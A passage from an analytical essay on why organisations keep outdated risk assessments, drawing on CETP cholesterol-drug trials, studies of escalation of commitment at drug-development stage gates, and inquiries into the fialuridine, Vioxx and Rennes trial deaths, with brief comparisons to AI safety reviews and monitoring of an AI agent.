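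|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | Up 72% | LDL down 25% | 6.2% against 5.0% of patients |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | Up about 25% | No change in LDL | 8.3% against 8.0% of patients |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | Up 132% | LDL down 37% | 12.9% against 12.8% of patients |
| Anacetrapib | About 30,000 | About doubled | Non-HDL down 17 mg/dl | 9% fewer with the drug |

Torcetrapib's trial ended early because 93 patients taking it had died, compared with 59 taking a placebo. Nobody knew why at the time. Another review, *Obicetrapib*, explains that researchers later found the drug raised blood pressure and disturbed several hormones through effects specific to its structure. A different drug could avoid those effects, so it was reasonable to try one.

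Dalcetrapib's failure was stronger evidence against the founding assumption, because the drug raised HDL without changing LDL and did not reduce cardiovascular events. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and did not reduce them either. Its trial lasted a median of only 28 months, and cholesterol treatment helps less in the first year, but Armitage and colleagues estimate that the drug's effect on LDL alone should have prevented about 9% of events. Genetic evidence also suggested that raising HDL was not protective. Among more than 150,000 people in China, CETP gene variants that raised HDL without lowering LDL were not associated with cardiovascular events.

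Anacetrapib's trial, REVEAL, followed patients for about four years and found the 9% reduction. According to *Pharmacological Intervention to Modulate HDL*, researchers would expect a benefit of roughly that size from the fall in non-HDL cholesterol, which leaves little of the benefit to attribute to HDL. The drug also built up in body fat, and its developer did not seek approval. In September 2026, however, the European Commission approved a fifth drug of this kind, obicetrapib, to treat high cholesterol. Its makers must still supply the final results of a trial that counts heart attacks and similar events, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026).

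After each failure, someone had an explanation that justified continuing the project. People defending an old decision do this too, but these explanations were better than excuses because they predicted what the next trial would find. Later drugs avoided torcetrapib's harms, and a longer trial with a real fall in non-HDL cholesterol showed a modest benefit. Continuing was defensible, though companies hoping for a very large market would probably have continued on weaker grounds too. More than 70,000 patients took part in the four trials, and none of the four drugs became a routine treatment.

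A similar decision arose in November 2026, when the drug pelacarsen failed to reduce cardiovascular events significantly in a trial of 8,323 patients. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, an interview with Campbell (2026), the researcher Kausik Ray says he still believes that this particle causes heart disease but is less sure that lowering it will prevent events. He has separated these two assumptions and revised the one that the trial tested. He wonders whether the treatment would work in patients with higher levels, in patients whose other risks are uncontrolled, or over a longer period. But unless researchers decide in advance which results would count against these possibilities, they could use each failed trial to justify another.

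### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule takes both the cost of overreacting and the cost of delay into account. An organisation should review an assessment when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that an assumption has failed, L is the loss that a review would avert if it has, and C is the cost of the review.

Suppose an assumption at Calder has a 2% chance of having failed in a given month. A monitor raises an alert in 80% of the months in which the assumption has failed, and in 5% of the months in which it still holds. In 1,000 such months, the assumption fails in 20, and the monitor catches 16 of those failures. It also raises 49 false alerts in the other 980 months. Of the 65 alerts, 16 are genuine, so after one alert

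p = 16 / 65 ≈ 25%.

Although three out of four alerts are false, reviewing the project after an alert is still worthwhile if the review would avert a loss of more than about four times its cost. Without an alert, the probability of a failure is about 0.4% (4 missed failures in 935 quiet months), and the loss would have to be more than 200 times the cost to justify a review. A second alert from an independent source would raise the probability to about 84%. A repeat from the same monitor would raise it much less, because whatever caused a false alert the first time may cause another.

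Now suppose the review costs $20,000. If the assumption has failed, there is a 10% chance of a $2 million incident this month, and a review would prevent half of such incidents. L is then $100,000, and p × L is about $25,000, so Calder should review. If half of the loss would fall on customers whom Calder never compensates, the company counts only about $12,000 and skips the review. The head of engineering has even less reason to start one, because it would also cause him or her embarrassment equivalent to a $20,000 loss. As the agency argument holds, the same rule and evidence therefore lead to different decisions depending on whose losses the decision-maker counts.

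### Continuing is not a reason to keep the old assessment

Calder may be right to keep using its agent whatever the review finds. Continuing makes sense if the agent saves $100,000 a month and the expected loss after the alert is about $49,000 (25% × 10% × $2 million, before rounding). But the safety case still contains the old probability, not the new one used in this calculation.

The old document matters because people use it for other decisions. In July a second team asks to give the agent access to payment records, which would also save $100,000 a month but could lead to a $20 million incident. The team uses January's 2%, calculates an expected loss of $40,000, and goes ahead. Using 25%, it would have calculated about $490,000 and decided against it. Continuing the original project was the right decision, but the unrevised assessment led the second team to make a bad one.

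The REVEAL drug trial shows that an organisation can continue a project while revising its assessment of it. The researchers kept testing a drug that doubled HDL cholesterol. *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, the paper on the trial's design, acknowledges that there was little evidence that raising HDL reduces vascular events. It also reports that adding niacin, an older drug that raises HDL by 14% to 20%, to standard treatment had not reduced cardiovascular events and had caused serious side effects. A reader could see that the original reason for the drugs had weakened and judge the trial by what it might still show about LDL. An organisation can also avoid the conflict by relaxing its standard, as some AI developers have done by rewriting their risk thresholds, but then it should record that the standard changed without any change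 in the evidence.

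## Why failing drug projects pass their stage gates

The companies that kept developing HDL drugs had reasons to continue after each failure, but by then they had also spent a great deal. We can't tell from this one history whether they continued because of what they had learned or because of what they had already spent. We might be able to tell from thousands of drug projects, because companies make the same kind of decision at the same points in each one, and public registries record much of what happens.

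### How a stage gate works

A stage gate is a scheduled review that a project must pass before entering its next phase. The main gates for a drug come between the phases of human trials. Phase I mostly tests safety, often on fewer than 30 people. Phase II gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to look for the right dose and signs that it works, and Phase III can involve several thousand. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites average costs of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in 2000 dollars. Each approval therefore commits the company to spending more than all the earlier trials cost together.

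A textbook from J. Ross Publishing (2026) gives criteria for progressing, holding or terminating a drug project. In large companies, senior managers decide and choose among many drugs, while in small ones the people who run the project often decide themselves. The decision-makers consider the trial's results and side effects, the cost of the next phase, the likely market and what competitors are doing. Doctors, statisticians and marketing staff each understand part of this evidence. Kaitin, a specialist quoted in the trade magazine PharmExec, says few firms know how to get such people to speak a common language and then decide together.

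Trial results seldom settle whether a drug should advance. Guedj and Scharfstein put "successful" in quotation marks when they describe a trial, because reasonable people often interpret the same results differently. Loose criteria make this worse. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its Phase II trial measures five outcomes, each with a 10% chance of looking good by luck. If the company names one outcome in advance, the drug has a 10% chance of passing. If the team can choose the best-looking outcome afterwards, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%, assuming the outcomes are independent, even if nobody misreports anything.

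The people presenting the evidence may also have reasons to want a pass. "If you reward progression, you will get progression," Hal Barron, then head of research at GlaxoSmithKline, told a conference (quoted in Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge*, 2018). Some companies have tried "quick-kill" strategies, which aim to stop weak drugs before the expensive trials. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, ask how companies can overcome the barriers to such strategies. The problem can begin before the first human trial, because companies sometimes apply to start testing a drug in people despite unpromising data, according to The Medicine Maker's introduction to an interview with Lendrem.

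### Delays that say nothing about the drug

Companies tend to continue the drug projects they have spent the most on, but this is weak evidence that past spending makes them continue, because they also usually spend more on projects that look promising. To tell whether they continue because of the money already spent or because they have learned the drug is promising, researchers need cases where spending rose for reasons unrelated to the drug's merits.

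Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, found excess commitment in drug projects whose trials ran late. They studied 11,228 projects that American companies began between 1985 and 2019, each testing one drug for one disease. For about 9,900 of these, they could compare the end date the company registered at the start with the actual end date. The average trial finished almost a year late, though half were no more than three months late. Guenzel and Liu kept only Phase I and II trials that had met their goals, so that a failed trial would not be the reason for stopping a project. These figures come from the February 2024 version and may differ from those in the Review of Financial Studies, which has since accepted the paper, according to Guenzel's Wharton page.

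A company can't recover the time and money lost to a delay, and the delay slightly worsens the drug's prospects by leaving fewer years of sales before the patent expires. Yet companies were less likely to stop delayed projects. About 31% of all projects ended at this point, and an additional 19 months of delay (one standard deviation) lowered that figure by about 4 percentage points. The result held when Guenzel and Liu allowed for differences between companies, diseases, trial phases and starting dates.

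Drugs with longer delays did not have higher outside estimates of their chance of approval or higher expected sales, as they might if delay were a sign of a better drug. They also weren't tested at more doses, though testing several doses may take longer and teach a team more.

Guenzel and Liu then isolated delays caused by crowding. A clinic can handle only so many trials at once, so recruiting and monitoring patients takes longer when other companies bring in more of them. For each trial, the researchers measured how much the number of trial participants in each clinic's postal area grew between the trial's start and end. They used the area with the largest growth, because a trial can't finish until its last site has reported. A rise of one standard deviation in crowding delayed a trial by nearly four months, and these delays also made companies less likely to stop.

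This method works only if crowding affects the decision through delay alone. A scientific breakthrough could fill the clinics with trials for one disease and also improve the prospects of every drug for it. Guenzel and Liu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring crowding only by patients in trials for other diseases, and the result hardly changed. Better clinics might also attract more patients and produce more convincing results, but 26 measures of hospital quality had no meaningful relationship with crowding.

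The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the table, Guenzel and Liu's monthly estimates are multiplied by twelve.

| Projects | Fall in the chance of termination for each extra year of delay |
|---|---|
| All | 2.4 percentage points |
| All, counting only delay caused by crowding | 4.0 to 6.4 points |
| After Phase I | 1.8 points |
| After Phase II | 2.4 points |
| Companies with more than ten projects | 2.5 points |
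| New chief executive since the trial began | 2.3 points |
| Same chief executive throughout | 4.3 points |

Guenzel and Liu describe the crowding estimates as similar in size to the simpler ones, but the larger crowding estimate is more than twice its simpler counterpart. It is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 11 points a year, so the two could be consistent.

Guenzel and Liu also studied cost increases caused by exchange rates. Companies usually pay for foreign trials in local currency, so a trial becomes more expensive when the dollar falls. A one-standard-deviation increase of this kind lowered the chance of termination by 1.75 percentage points. This is a useful check because a company might learn something about the drug from a longer trial, but not from a weaker dollar.

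The main remaining doubt is about which projects were in the sample. A company that goes through a long delay and still completes a successful trial may have been keener on the drug from the beginning. Comparing projects within the same company and disease reduces this problem but can't remove it. Because the study included only trials that met their goals, it also provides little evidence about how companies treat a drug that has plainly failed.

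### When persistence did some good

Guenzel and Liu call the effect "excess" commitment because, in their model, a company with no conflicts of interest would ignore past delay. This commitment may still have given patients some drugs that such a company would have dropped. Among drugs for rare diseases, which often have few treatments or none, a six-month delay from crowding raised the chance of eventual approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of just over 10%.

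This persistence led companies to start fewer new projects. After crowding made a trial finish a year late, the company started about one fewer new project over the following year (the median was four). Nearly all of the reduction was in other diseases.

Guenzel and Liu found no statistically significant rise in reports of harm from approved drugs, but they examined only 438 approved projects. They estimated about 1% more reports for each month of delay, with a 95% range from roughly 3% fewer to 6% more. Over a year's delay, that range allows for either a large increase or a large decrease, so the result is only weakly reassuring.

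### The chief executive who started the trial

Delay had about twice the effect when the same chief executive led the company at the start and end of the trial, as one would expect if people defend what they approved. But the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057), and companies don't replace their chief executives at random. A new one may have instructions to cut the research budget, for example.

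Even under a new chief executive, each year of delay lowered the chance of termination by 2.3 percentage points. So only about half of the effect found under a continuing chief executive could depend on the same person staying in charge. The average company in the full sample had 136 projects, and a chief executive could hardly have been attached to them all. Scientists and middle managers who stayed with a project could explain some of the effect that remained under new chief executives, either because they believed in the drug or because their jobs depended on it.

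The effect of delay was also about 50% stronger when a chief executive's wealth was one standard deviation more sensitive to the company's share price. Guenzel and Liu explain this with a model in which investors can't observe a manager's ability, and a long delay makes them suspect that she is a poor manager. If she then stops the project and looks for another job, her reputation is already damaged, so she is better off continuing.

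But younger chief executives, who have more of their careers left to protect, responded to delay no differently from older ones. Guenzel and Liu take this as a sign that reputation is only part of the reason, and that people also continue projects to avoid admitting a mistake or accepting a loss. The age comparison is weak evidence by itself, because older executives may care just as much about how their careers end.

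Guenzel (The Journal of Finance, 2025) found a similar pattern in company mergers. In some mergers the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares, so the price rises if the stock market goes up before the deal closes. According to Wharton's summary, buyers who had paid more for this reason were less likely to sell the acquired business later. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these price shocks reduced the rate of sale by 8% to 9%. The effect appeared mainly while the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office. Personal responsibility therefore seems to matter beyond drug development, though executives may also keep a costly purchase because they expect investors to hold a sale against them.

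### Companies with only one drug

Managers should have the strongest incentive to continue a drug project when their company will have nothing left if they stop. Guedj and Scharfstein examined this using 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Established companies developed 139 of them. Young companies, which typically had only one or two drugs in development and none on the market, developed the other 96.

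Their model begins with the decision that would be best for shareholders. A company should start Phase II when

p × X − I ≥ A,

where p is the chance of success, X is the value of the drug after a successful trial, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. If the manager also gains b from keeping the project alive, she will continue when

p × X − I + b ≥ A.

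Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $20 million and the abandoned drug is worth nothing. Shareholders should want at least a 10% chance of success. A manager who values her job and her specialised knowledge at $10 million will accept 5%. In a large company, the senior managers who decide whether to continue also like to see drugs advance, but they don't lose their jobs when they replace one drug with another.

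If this is right, young companies should take more drugs into Phase II and then fail more often. A shortage of cash should limit the problem, because outside investors will refuse to fund a trial they expect to lose money on. The results fit both predictions.

| Company | Drugs that entered Phase II within two years | Of those, drugs that entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
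| Young, with little cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Young, with more cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

Young companies with at least $30 million in cash ran 31 Phase II trials and got one drug to Phase III, while established companies ran about three trials for each drug that got there. One success is too few to give a reliable rate, but the richer young companies' clinical results were also worse. Tumours shrank in about 4% of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12% in established companies' trials.

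Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that young companies were taking bigger risks in pursuit of bigger rewards. Their drugs were about as novel as the others, and the seven that reached the market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for 17 drugs from established companies. Greater skill at running trials could explain why large companies' drugs did better in Phase II, but it doesn't easily explain why young companies with more cash did worse than those with less.

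A partner with money at stake did not seem to help. In 62.5% of cases, the young company had an alliance, usually with a large drug company that helped pay for development in return for rights to the drug. These projects were about as likely to enter Phase II as those that young companies developed alone.

Guedj and Scharfstein interpret their results as a conflict between managers and shareholders, but they acknowledge that b could also stand for excessive optimism. These data can't show whether a founder who has spent ten years on a drug continues because she would lose her company if she stopped or because she believes the next trial will work.

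A large portfolio doesn't fully solve the problem either. Most of the projects Guenzel and Liu studied belonged to companies with more than ten projects, and delay affected those companies' decisions about as much as it did in the whole sample. Having other drugs to develop probably removes the fear of being left with nothing, but the people responsible for each project may still resist stopping it.

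### Attempts to stop sooner

Lévesque, Subramanian and van de Vrande studied about 1,300 projects at an earlier stage, when companies were still searching for a usable drug. Highly risk-averse companies took longer to stop projects aimed at creating the first drug of its kind, York University's news site YFile reports. Lévesque explains that these companies worry more about risk than about return. That doesn't fully account for the delay, since stopping would also end the risk. The managers may have been trying to avoid the certain loss that comes with stopping, as prospect theory would suggest, but the finding doesn't establish that.

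The same researchers, however, advise companies to wait longer before stopping a project when the drug is neither the first of its kind nor one of many similar drugs, because such projects balance risk and return. An organisation can therefore cancel some projects too late and others too early, and a general instruction to cancel more of them would correct only the late cancellations.

According to Bloomberg, Mene Pangalos took charge of research at AstraZeneca around 2010, shut down about half of the projects and introduced a stricter system for moving drugs forward. The company judged projects by the "five Rs": the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The share of its drug candidates that passed all their clinical tests rose from about 4% before the change to 19% afterwards.

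Cancelling projects can raise the success rate without producing more drugs. Suppose 4 of 100 projects would succeed. If the company cancels 50 that would have failed, the success rate among the remaining 50 is 8%. To reach 19% this way, it would have to cancel 79 projects and keep all four good ones. Cancelling half of the projects therefore can't account for the whole rise, but the new criteria don't necessarily account for the rest.

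Pangalos also looked for partners to develop doubtful drugs, which may have removed some likely failures from AstraZeneca's figures. The company had new leadership and was starting different projects. Companies tend to overhaul their research after an unusually bad period, and the next period will often be better whatever they do. In 2018 Pangalos called the improvement "a blip" and said it would need to last another five or ten years. That year, an AstraZeneca lupus drug failed in late trials, though Pangalos said its earlier data had "looked amazing".

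A fairer test would randomly assign half of a company's projects to the new criteria and half to the old, then compare the number of useful drugs each half produced as well as the success rates. A company can raise its success rate by cancelling everything uncertain, including drugs that would have worked, and usually nobody finds out which drugs those were.

### Commitment, information and incentives

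What drug companies can learn from competitors probably affects their decisions. In 2017 an amended American rule required them to disclose the results of their clinical trials. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that companies may slow their own projects when they expect others to disclose more. They may be waiting to learn from competitors' results before spending more.

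Commitment also makes companies less likely to stop a project. Guenzel and Liu's study of delays and exchange rates is better evidence of this than Staw's experiment with students, because the companies were deciding about their own drugs. But the effect is modest. With an extra delay of 19 months, companies would stop about 27 projects in 100 instead of 31. Most continued projects probably continue for ordinary scientific and commercial reasons, so a company's persistence after bad news is poor evidence of bias in any one case.

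The drug studies give somewhat more support to the explanation that people continue projects because they benefit from doing so than to the explanation that they defend what they approved. The behaviour of young companies closely fits their managers' incentives, including how it varies with the cash available. The findings on chief executives support both explanations and, like the earlier evidence on executive turnover, can't show how much each contributes.

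Poor communication explains less, because a gate puts the results in front of the people who must decide, on a known date. Problems are noticed sooner, but companies still let past spending influence their decisions. Failure to notice problems may matter more between gates, or where there are no gates. These studies don't test that, because they begin with projects that had reached a decision.

Like the escalation experiments, the studies of drug projects record only whether people continued. A committee may have lowered its estimate of a drug's chances and still approved the next trial.

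### How far an AI safety review resembles a gate

Unlike an AI safety team, a drug committee decides whether a drug is worth more money, and safety is one consideration among several. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), which analysed more than 3,000 drug projects, notes that companies choose which drugs to advance partly by how profitable they expect the market to be. Epistemic AI (2026), a software vendor, analysed 3,180 trials that companies had terminated between 2013 and 2023, and found that business reasons such as mergers and changed priorities had overtaken poor efficacy as the leading cause in Phases II and III. A safe drug can fail its gate because a competitor reached the market first, but the conclusion of an AI safety case should not depend on how much the model will earn.

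When a drug company continues a weak project, it mostly wastes its own money, at least if its trials are well run. An AI developer that continues with an unsafe model may harm people who have no share in its profits, so findings about drug companies could understate the problem.

A drug's molecule stays the same from one phase to the next, so each trial adds to what the company knows about it. But an AI model may change between reviews, and earlier tests then describe a system that people no longer use. A drug also can't enter Phase II until somebody approves the trial, but a released model keeps running unless somebody stops it. The closest equivalent to a stage gate is therefore the decision to release the model.

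Guenzel and Liu's method could work for that decision. Suppose a shortage of computer chips delays one model by six months while a similar model finishes on time. The shortage is unrelated to how safe either model is. If reviewers approved delayed models more readily than on-time models with comparable test results, the developer would have evidence that commitment was influencing its safety decisions. It would need many such releases to detect an effect as small as the one in drug trials, so even a large developer might have to pool its records with others.

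## How drug safety reviews fell behind the evidence

Trial registries record whether a company continued with a drug, but not how its staff interpreted the evidence. Inquiries into fatal drug trials are more informative because investigators work out who saw each warning and how they explained it. These inquiries can help show whether reviewers never see the evidence against an assumption or see it and explain it away.

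Inquiries also encourage hindsight because they happen only after something has gone badly wrong, when every earlier oddity looks like a warning. Many patients in drug trials are already ill, and some would get worse even without the drug. It is only fair to judge reviewers by what they could have known at the time.

### Liver failure in a hepatitis trial

Fialuridine was an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. In March 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a six-month trial of the drug, sponsored by the drug company Eli Lilly. On June 25 one of the 15 patients, who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier, went to hospital with a failing liver. The NIH halted the trial the next day, but the damage continued without the drug. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants. These details come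 from the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), an independent study the government commissioned.

The trial relied on the assumption that fialuridine did not seriously harm the liver. Doctors usually check for such harm by measuring enzymes that leak from injured liver cells into the blood. In hepatitis B, these enzymes can also rise when a patient is improving, because the immune system destroys infected cells as it clears the virus. Lilly, the investigators and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed whether a rise should lead to a lower dose. They decided against such a rule because it might have ended treatment for patients the drug was helping.

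They had evidence for this interpretation. In an earlier trial, the virus fell sharply in nine patients, and enzymes rose in eight of them. The Institute of Medicine reports that in another trial, 13 patients without hepatitis B took the highest doses, and none had enzyme levels above three times the normal limit.

The first clear evidence against the assumption was the death of a 59-year-old man in January 1993. He had finished four weeks of fialuridine in September 1992, fallen ill in October and had his gallbladder removed in November, against the advice of NIH doctors. Experts now regard him as the drug's first clear victim, but at the time the investigators blamed the surgery. A liver sample from the operation, two months after his last dose, showed no more fat than samples from before treatment, whereas the autopsy showed a great deal. The damage therefore seemed to have begun after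 the operation.

The investigators reported the death to Lilly, the FDA and the NIH's ethics board, and told each new patient about it. But Lilly's brochure for investigators attributed it to complications of surgery. The Institute of Medicine thinks "cause unknown" would have been more accurate, and that wording would also have left open whether the drug contributed.

Four patients in an earlier trial had taken a second course of the drug. Three of them died within six months, and the fourth developed an inflamed pancreas. All four had HIV, and the Institute of Medicine assumed death rates of 10% to 20% a year for such patients. At the higher rate, each had about a 10% chance of dying within six months, so the chance that at least three of the four would die was about 0.4%. The deaths look like a strong warning, especially since 11 of the 15 patients in the 1993 trial were also taking the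 drug for a second time.

However, the investigators knew of only two of these deaths until July 1993. The third patient had died after the trial's four-week follow-up. At the same rate, the chance of at least two deaths was about 5%. One of the two patients they knew about had four viral infections, and the other had recently started a medicine known to inflame the pancreas. Even in retrospect, the Institute of Medicine considers such causes more plausible than fialuridine for all three deaths.

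Lilly also had evidence from a March 1993 study in which it gave fialuridine to 16 healthy volunteers and liver enzymes rose sharply in two. Neither had hepatitis B, so the disease, which was the usual explanation, could not have caused the rise. The consumer group Public Citizen (1993) argued that this result should have stopped the NIH trial. It accused Lilly of failing to tell the NIH promptly and of telling the FDA only on July 27, after three patients had died. By its count, three of the five patients who died had started the drug after one of the volunteers went to hospital.

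The Institute of Medicine gave the volunteers' results much less weight. They had taken only 10 mg, whereas earlier patients had apparently tolerated totals of 100 mg to more than 1,000 mg, and neither volunteer had symptoms. But if Public Citizen is right about the reporting, the NIH investigators never got to judge the results for themselves.

In early June patients began to report more nausea, vomiting and cramps. On June 22 the investigators met a Lilly representative and decided to continue for another week. The virus had declined in every patient and had become undetectable in six of the first ten, according to the Institute of Medicine. When a patient collapsed on June 25, the investigators connected the collapse to the man who had died in January, and they stopped the trial within 12 hours.

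### Disagreement over fault

In November 1993, an FDA task force reported that liver enzymes had more than tripled in 24 of 79 patients in three earlier trials. It also identified ten cases of illness or death that might have involved liver or pancreatic damage. The investigators and sponsors had attributed none of these to the drug. They seem to have considered each case separately, and no rule required a combined analysis.

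Judging cases separately can mislead even a careful reviewer. Suppose she thinks each of ten cases has an 80% chance of having a cause other than the drug. She will attribute all ten to other causes, but if the cases were independent, the chance that the drug caused none of them would be only 0.8^10, or about 11%. They aren't fully independent, because a harmless drug would have caused none of them, but her ten separate conclusions still don't show that the drug is probably harmless.

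The task force wanted sponsors to start by assuming that the drug had caused every such event. The Institute of Medicine rejected this because most approved medicines for serious diseases would look dangerous under the same rule. It also noted that enzymes were a poor guide to this harm, since they rose less than twofold on average in the seven patients with severe toxicity. A rule based on enzymes might have saved lives by stopping the drug for the wrong reason, but it could also have stopped useful drugs. The Institute of Medicine did agree that sponsors should compile such events and look for trends.

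An NIH panel concluded in 1994 that the deaths in the FIAU trial appeared to be "an unavoidable accident" (BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU*, 1994). The FDA had meanwhile sent warning letters to four scientists and two companies, accusing them of breaking rules on reporting and trial procedure. Some of the accusations concerned enzyme rises that the FDA's own antiviral division had known about, according to the National Academies' *Ancillary Issues Raised During The Period Following The H3x-Mc-Pppc Trial*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's report. When the panel criticised the FDA, the agency replied that it and the panel had addressed different questions (The Pharma Letter's *Federal scientists cleared by NIH*).

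The NIH and the FDA had both approved the trial, so each had a reason to prefer some conclusions to others. The Institute of Medicine was more independent, and it found neither negligence nor information that should have prevented the deaths. But it may have trusted the investigators too much. It argued that the doctors responsible for patients were the most likely to judge causes well, whereas Schultze and colleagues found that people responsible for a decision tend to weigh later evidence in favour of that decision. The Institute also recommended independent safety monitoring for trials like this one, which would reduce that problem.

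The NIH relied on the false assumption for about three months in this trial. It seems fairer to count this as a delay in detection, because the investigators had seriously considered the January death and had no earlier case to compare it with. On that reading, they learned of the problem on June 25, and revision took less than a day. If the January death instead counts as learning of the problem, they detected it without delay and took three months to revise the assumption.

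### Vioxx and the heart

Merck's explanation for the heart attacks linked to rofecoxib was easier to test. Merck had designed this painkiller, sold as Vioxx, to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The VIGOR trial compared it with one of those, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. The trial's researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart as aspirin does, according to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

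VIGOR could not test this suggestion because none of its patients took a placebo. If heart attacks are four times as common with one drug as with another, a direct comparison cannot show whether the first drug quadruples the risk, the second prevents three in four heart attacks, or both have some effect.

The suggestion was medically plausible, and studies published in 2001 and 2002 supported it. It also preserved the assumption that rofecoxib did not harm the heart. But it implied that patients taking rofecoxib should have no more heart attacks than patients taking a placebo, and Merck had already completed many placebo-controlled trials.

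In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib. Six were unpublished and became known only through lawsuits, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*. Merck had never disclosed the data on 36% of the patients. Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots, and calculated what the combined data would have shown at different dates.

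| Data available by | Risk with rofecoxib, compared with placebo | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 times | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 times | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 times | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 times | 1.16 to 1.76 | Below 0.001 |

By the usual statistical standard, the risk became apparent in June 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug. That date is uncertain because testing data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the chance of a false positive, but the result for April 2002 is stronger evidence of the risk.

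Reopening an assessment takes less evidence than withdrawing a drug. In December 2000 the best estimate was that rofecoxib doubled the risk, with a range from slight protection to almost a sixfold increase. This gave Merck a good reason to doubt that naproxen explained everything, even though it didn't prove harm.

A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions. In a letter that The Irish Times published as *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, the company added that the analysis contained no new data and that its authors were paid consultants to lawyers suing Merck. All the authors had worked for the plaintiffs, which is a good reason to check which trials and events they counted. But Merck also had an interest in the result, and if the data were not new, the company could have done the analysis itself.

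Documents from the lawsuits also show that in April 2001 Merck pooled two placebo-controlled trials and found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients taking rofecoxib, compared with 12 among 1,078 taking a placebo. Merck did not promptly give the FDA this analysis. In July it submitted figures based on a different method, which showed a smaller gap of 29 deaths to 17.

Outsiders had less evidence. Two later studies of medical records differ on when such records would have revealed the danger. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found a strong association with heart attacks in European data by the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found a statistically significant result in British records only after three years of sales. Both studies were retrospective,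 so they don't establish what a regulator could have seen at the time.

An FDA advisory committee discussed Vioxx in February 2001. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) examines the committee's deliberations and Merck's internal emails from that period, when the company was marketing the drug aggressively and seeking approval to sell it for rheumatoid arthritis. In 2002 the FDA initiated a label change to warn of possible heart risks. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* notes that large randomised trials had still not provided conclusive evidence.

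That evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of 2,587 patients that tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports 1.5 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patients a year with rofecoxib, compared with 0.78 with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Merck published VIGOR in November 2000, about 18 months after rofecoxib went on sale, so the detection delay was no longer than that. The revision delay was more than a year if it ended with the label change, and nearly four years if it ended with the withdrawal. The label change does count as a revision, but its warning described the risk as possible when Merck already had enough data to say more.

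### The morning after in Rennes

In January 2016 the French company Biotrial was testing a drug, BIA 10-2474, in Rennes for its Portuguese developer, Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. This was a first-in-human trial, in which researchers start with low doses and raise them in steps.

Bial and Biotrial assumed that volunteers could safely take repeated doses of 50 mg. An expert committee convened by ANSM, the French medicines regulator, found that the animal studies met current standards and had shown no comparable harm. Other companies had abandoned several similar drugs because they didn't work, without finding any specific toxicity (RAPS, an organisation for regulatory specialists).

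The high dose was a weakness that was visible beforehand. Murray reports in the trade publication Pharmafile that it was 10 to 40 times the amount thought to block FAAH completely. Exceeding that amount could add little to the intended effect but could increase any unintended ones.

On January 10 a volunteer taking 50 mg doses went to hospital with neurological symptoms, and he later died. The protocol called for repeated doses, and on the morning of January 11 staff gave the other volunteers in his group another dose. Biotrial and Bial stopped the trial later that day. They told the regulator on January 14, and by January 15 five more volunteers were in hospital, according to CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial*.

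The French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS (2016), did not fault the conditions under which the regulator authorised the trial. The trade publication PMLive reports that IGAS did not object to the protocol either, but criticised how Biotrial carried it out. The failings IGAS identified included continuing to give the drug after the first volunteer went to hospital, not confirming consent and informing the authorities late (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016)).

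Biotrial responded to the preliminary report by saying that the supposed failings had not caused the injuries, according to AFP's *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016). That may be true. All six injured volunteers had already taken several 50 mg doses, the expert committee could not explain exactly how the drug had caused the damage, and nobody knows whether the last dose made any difference.

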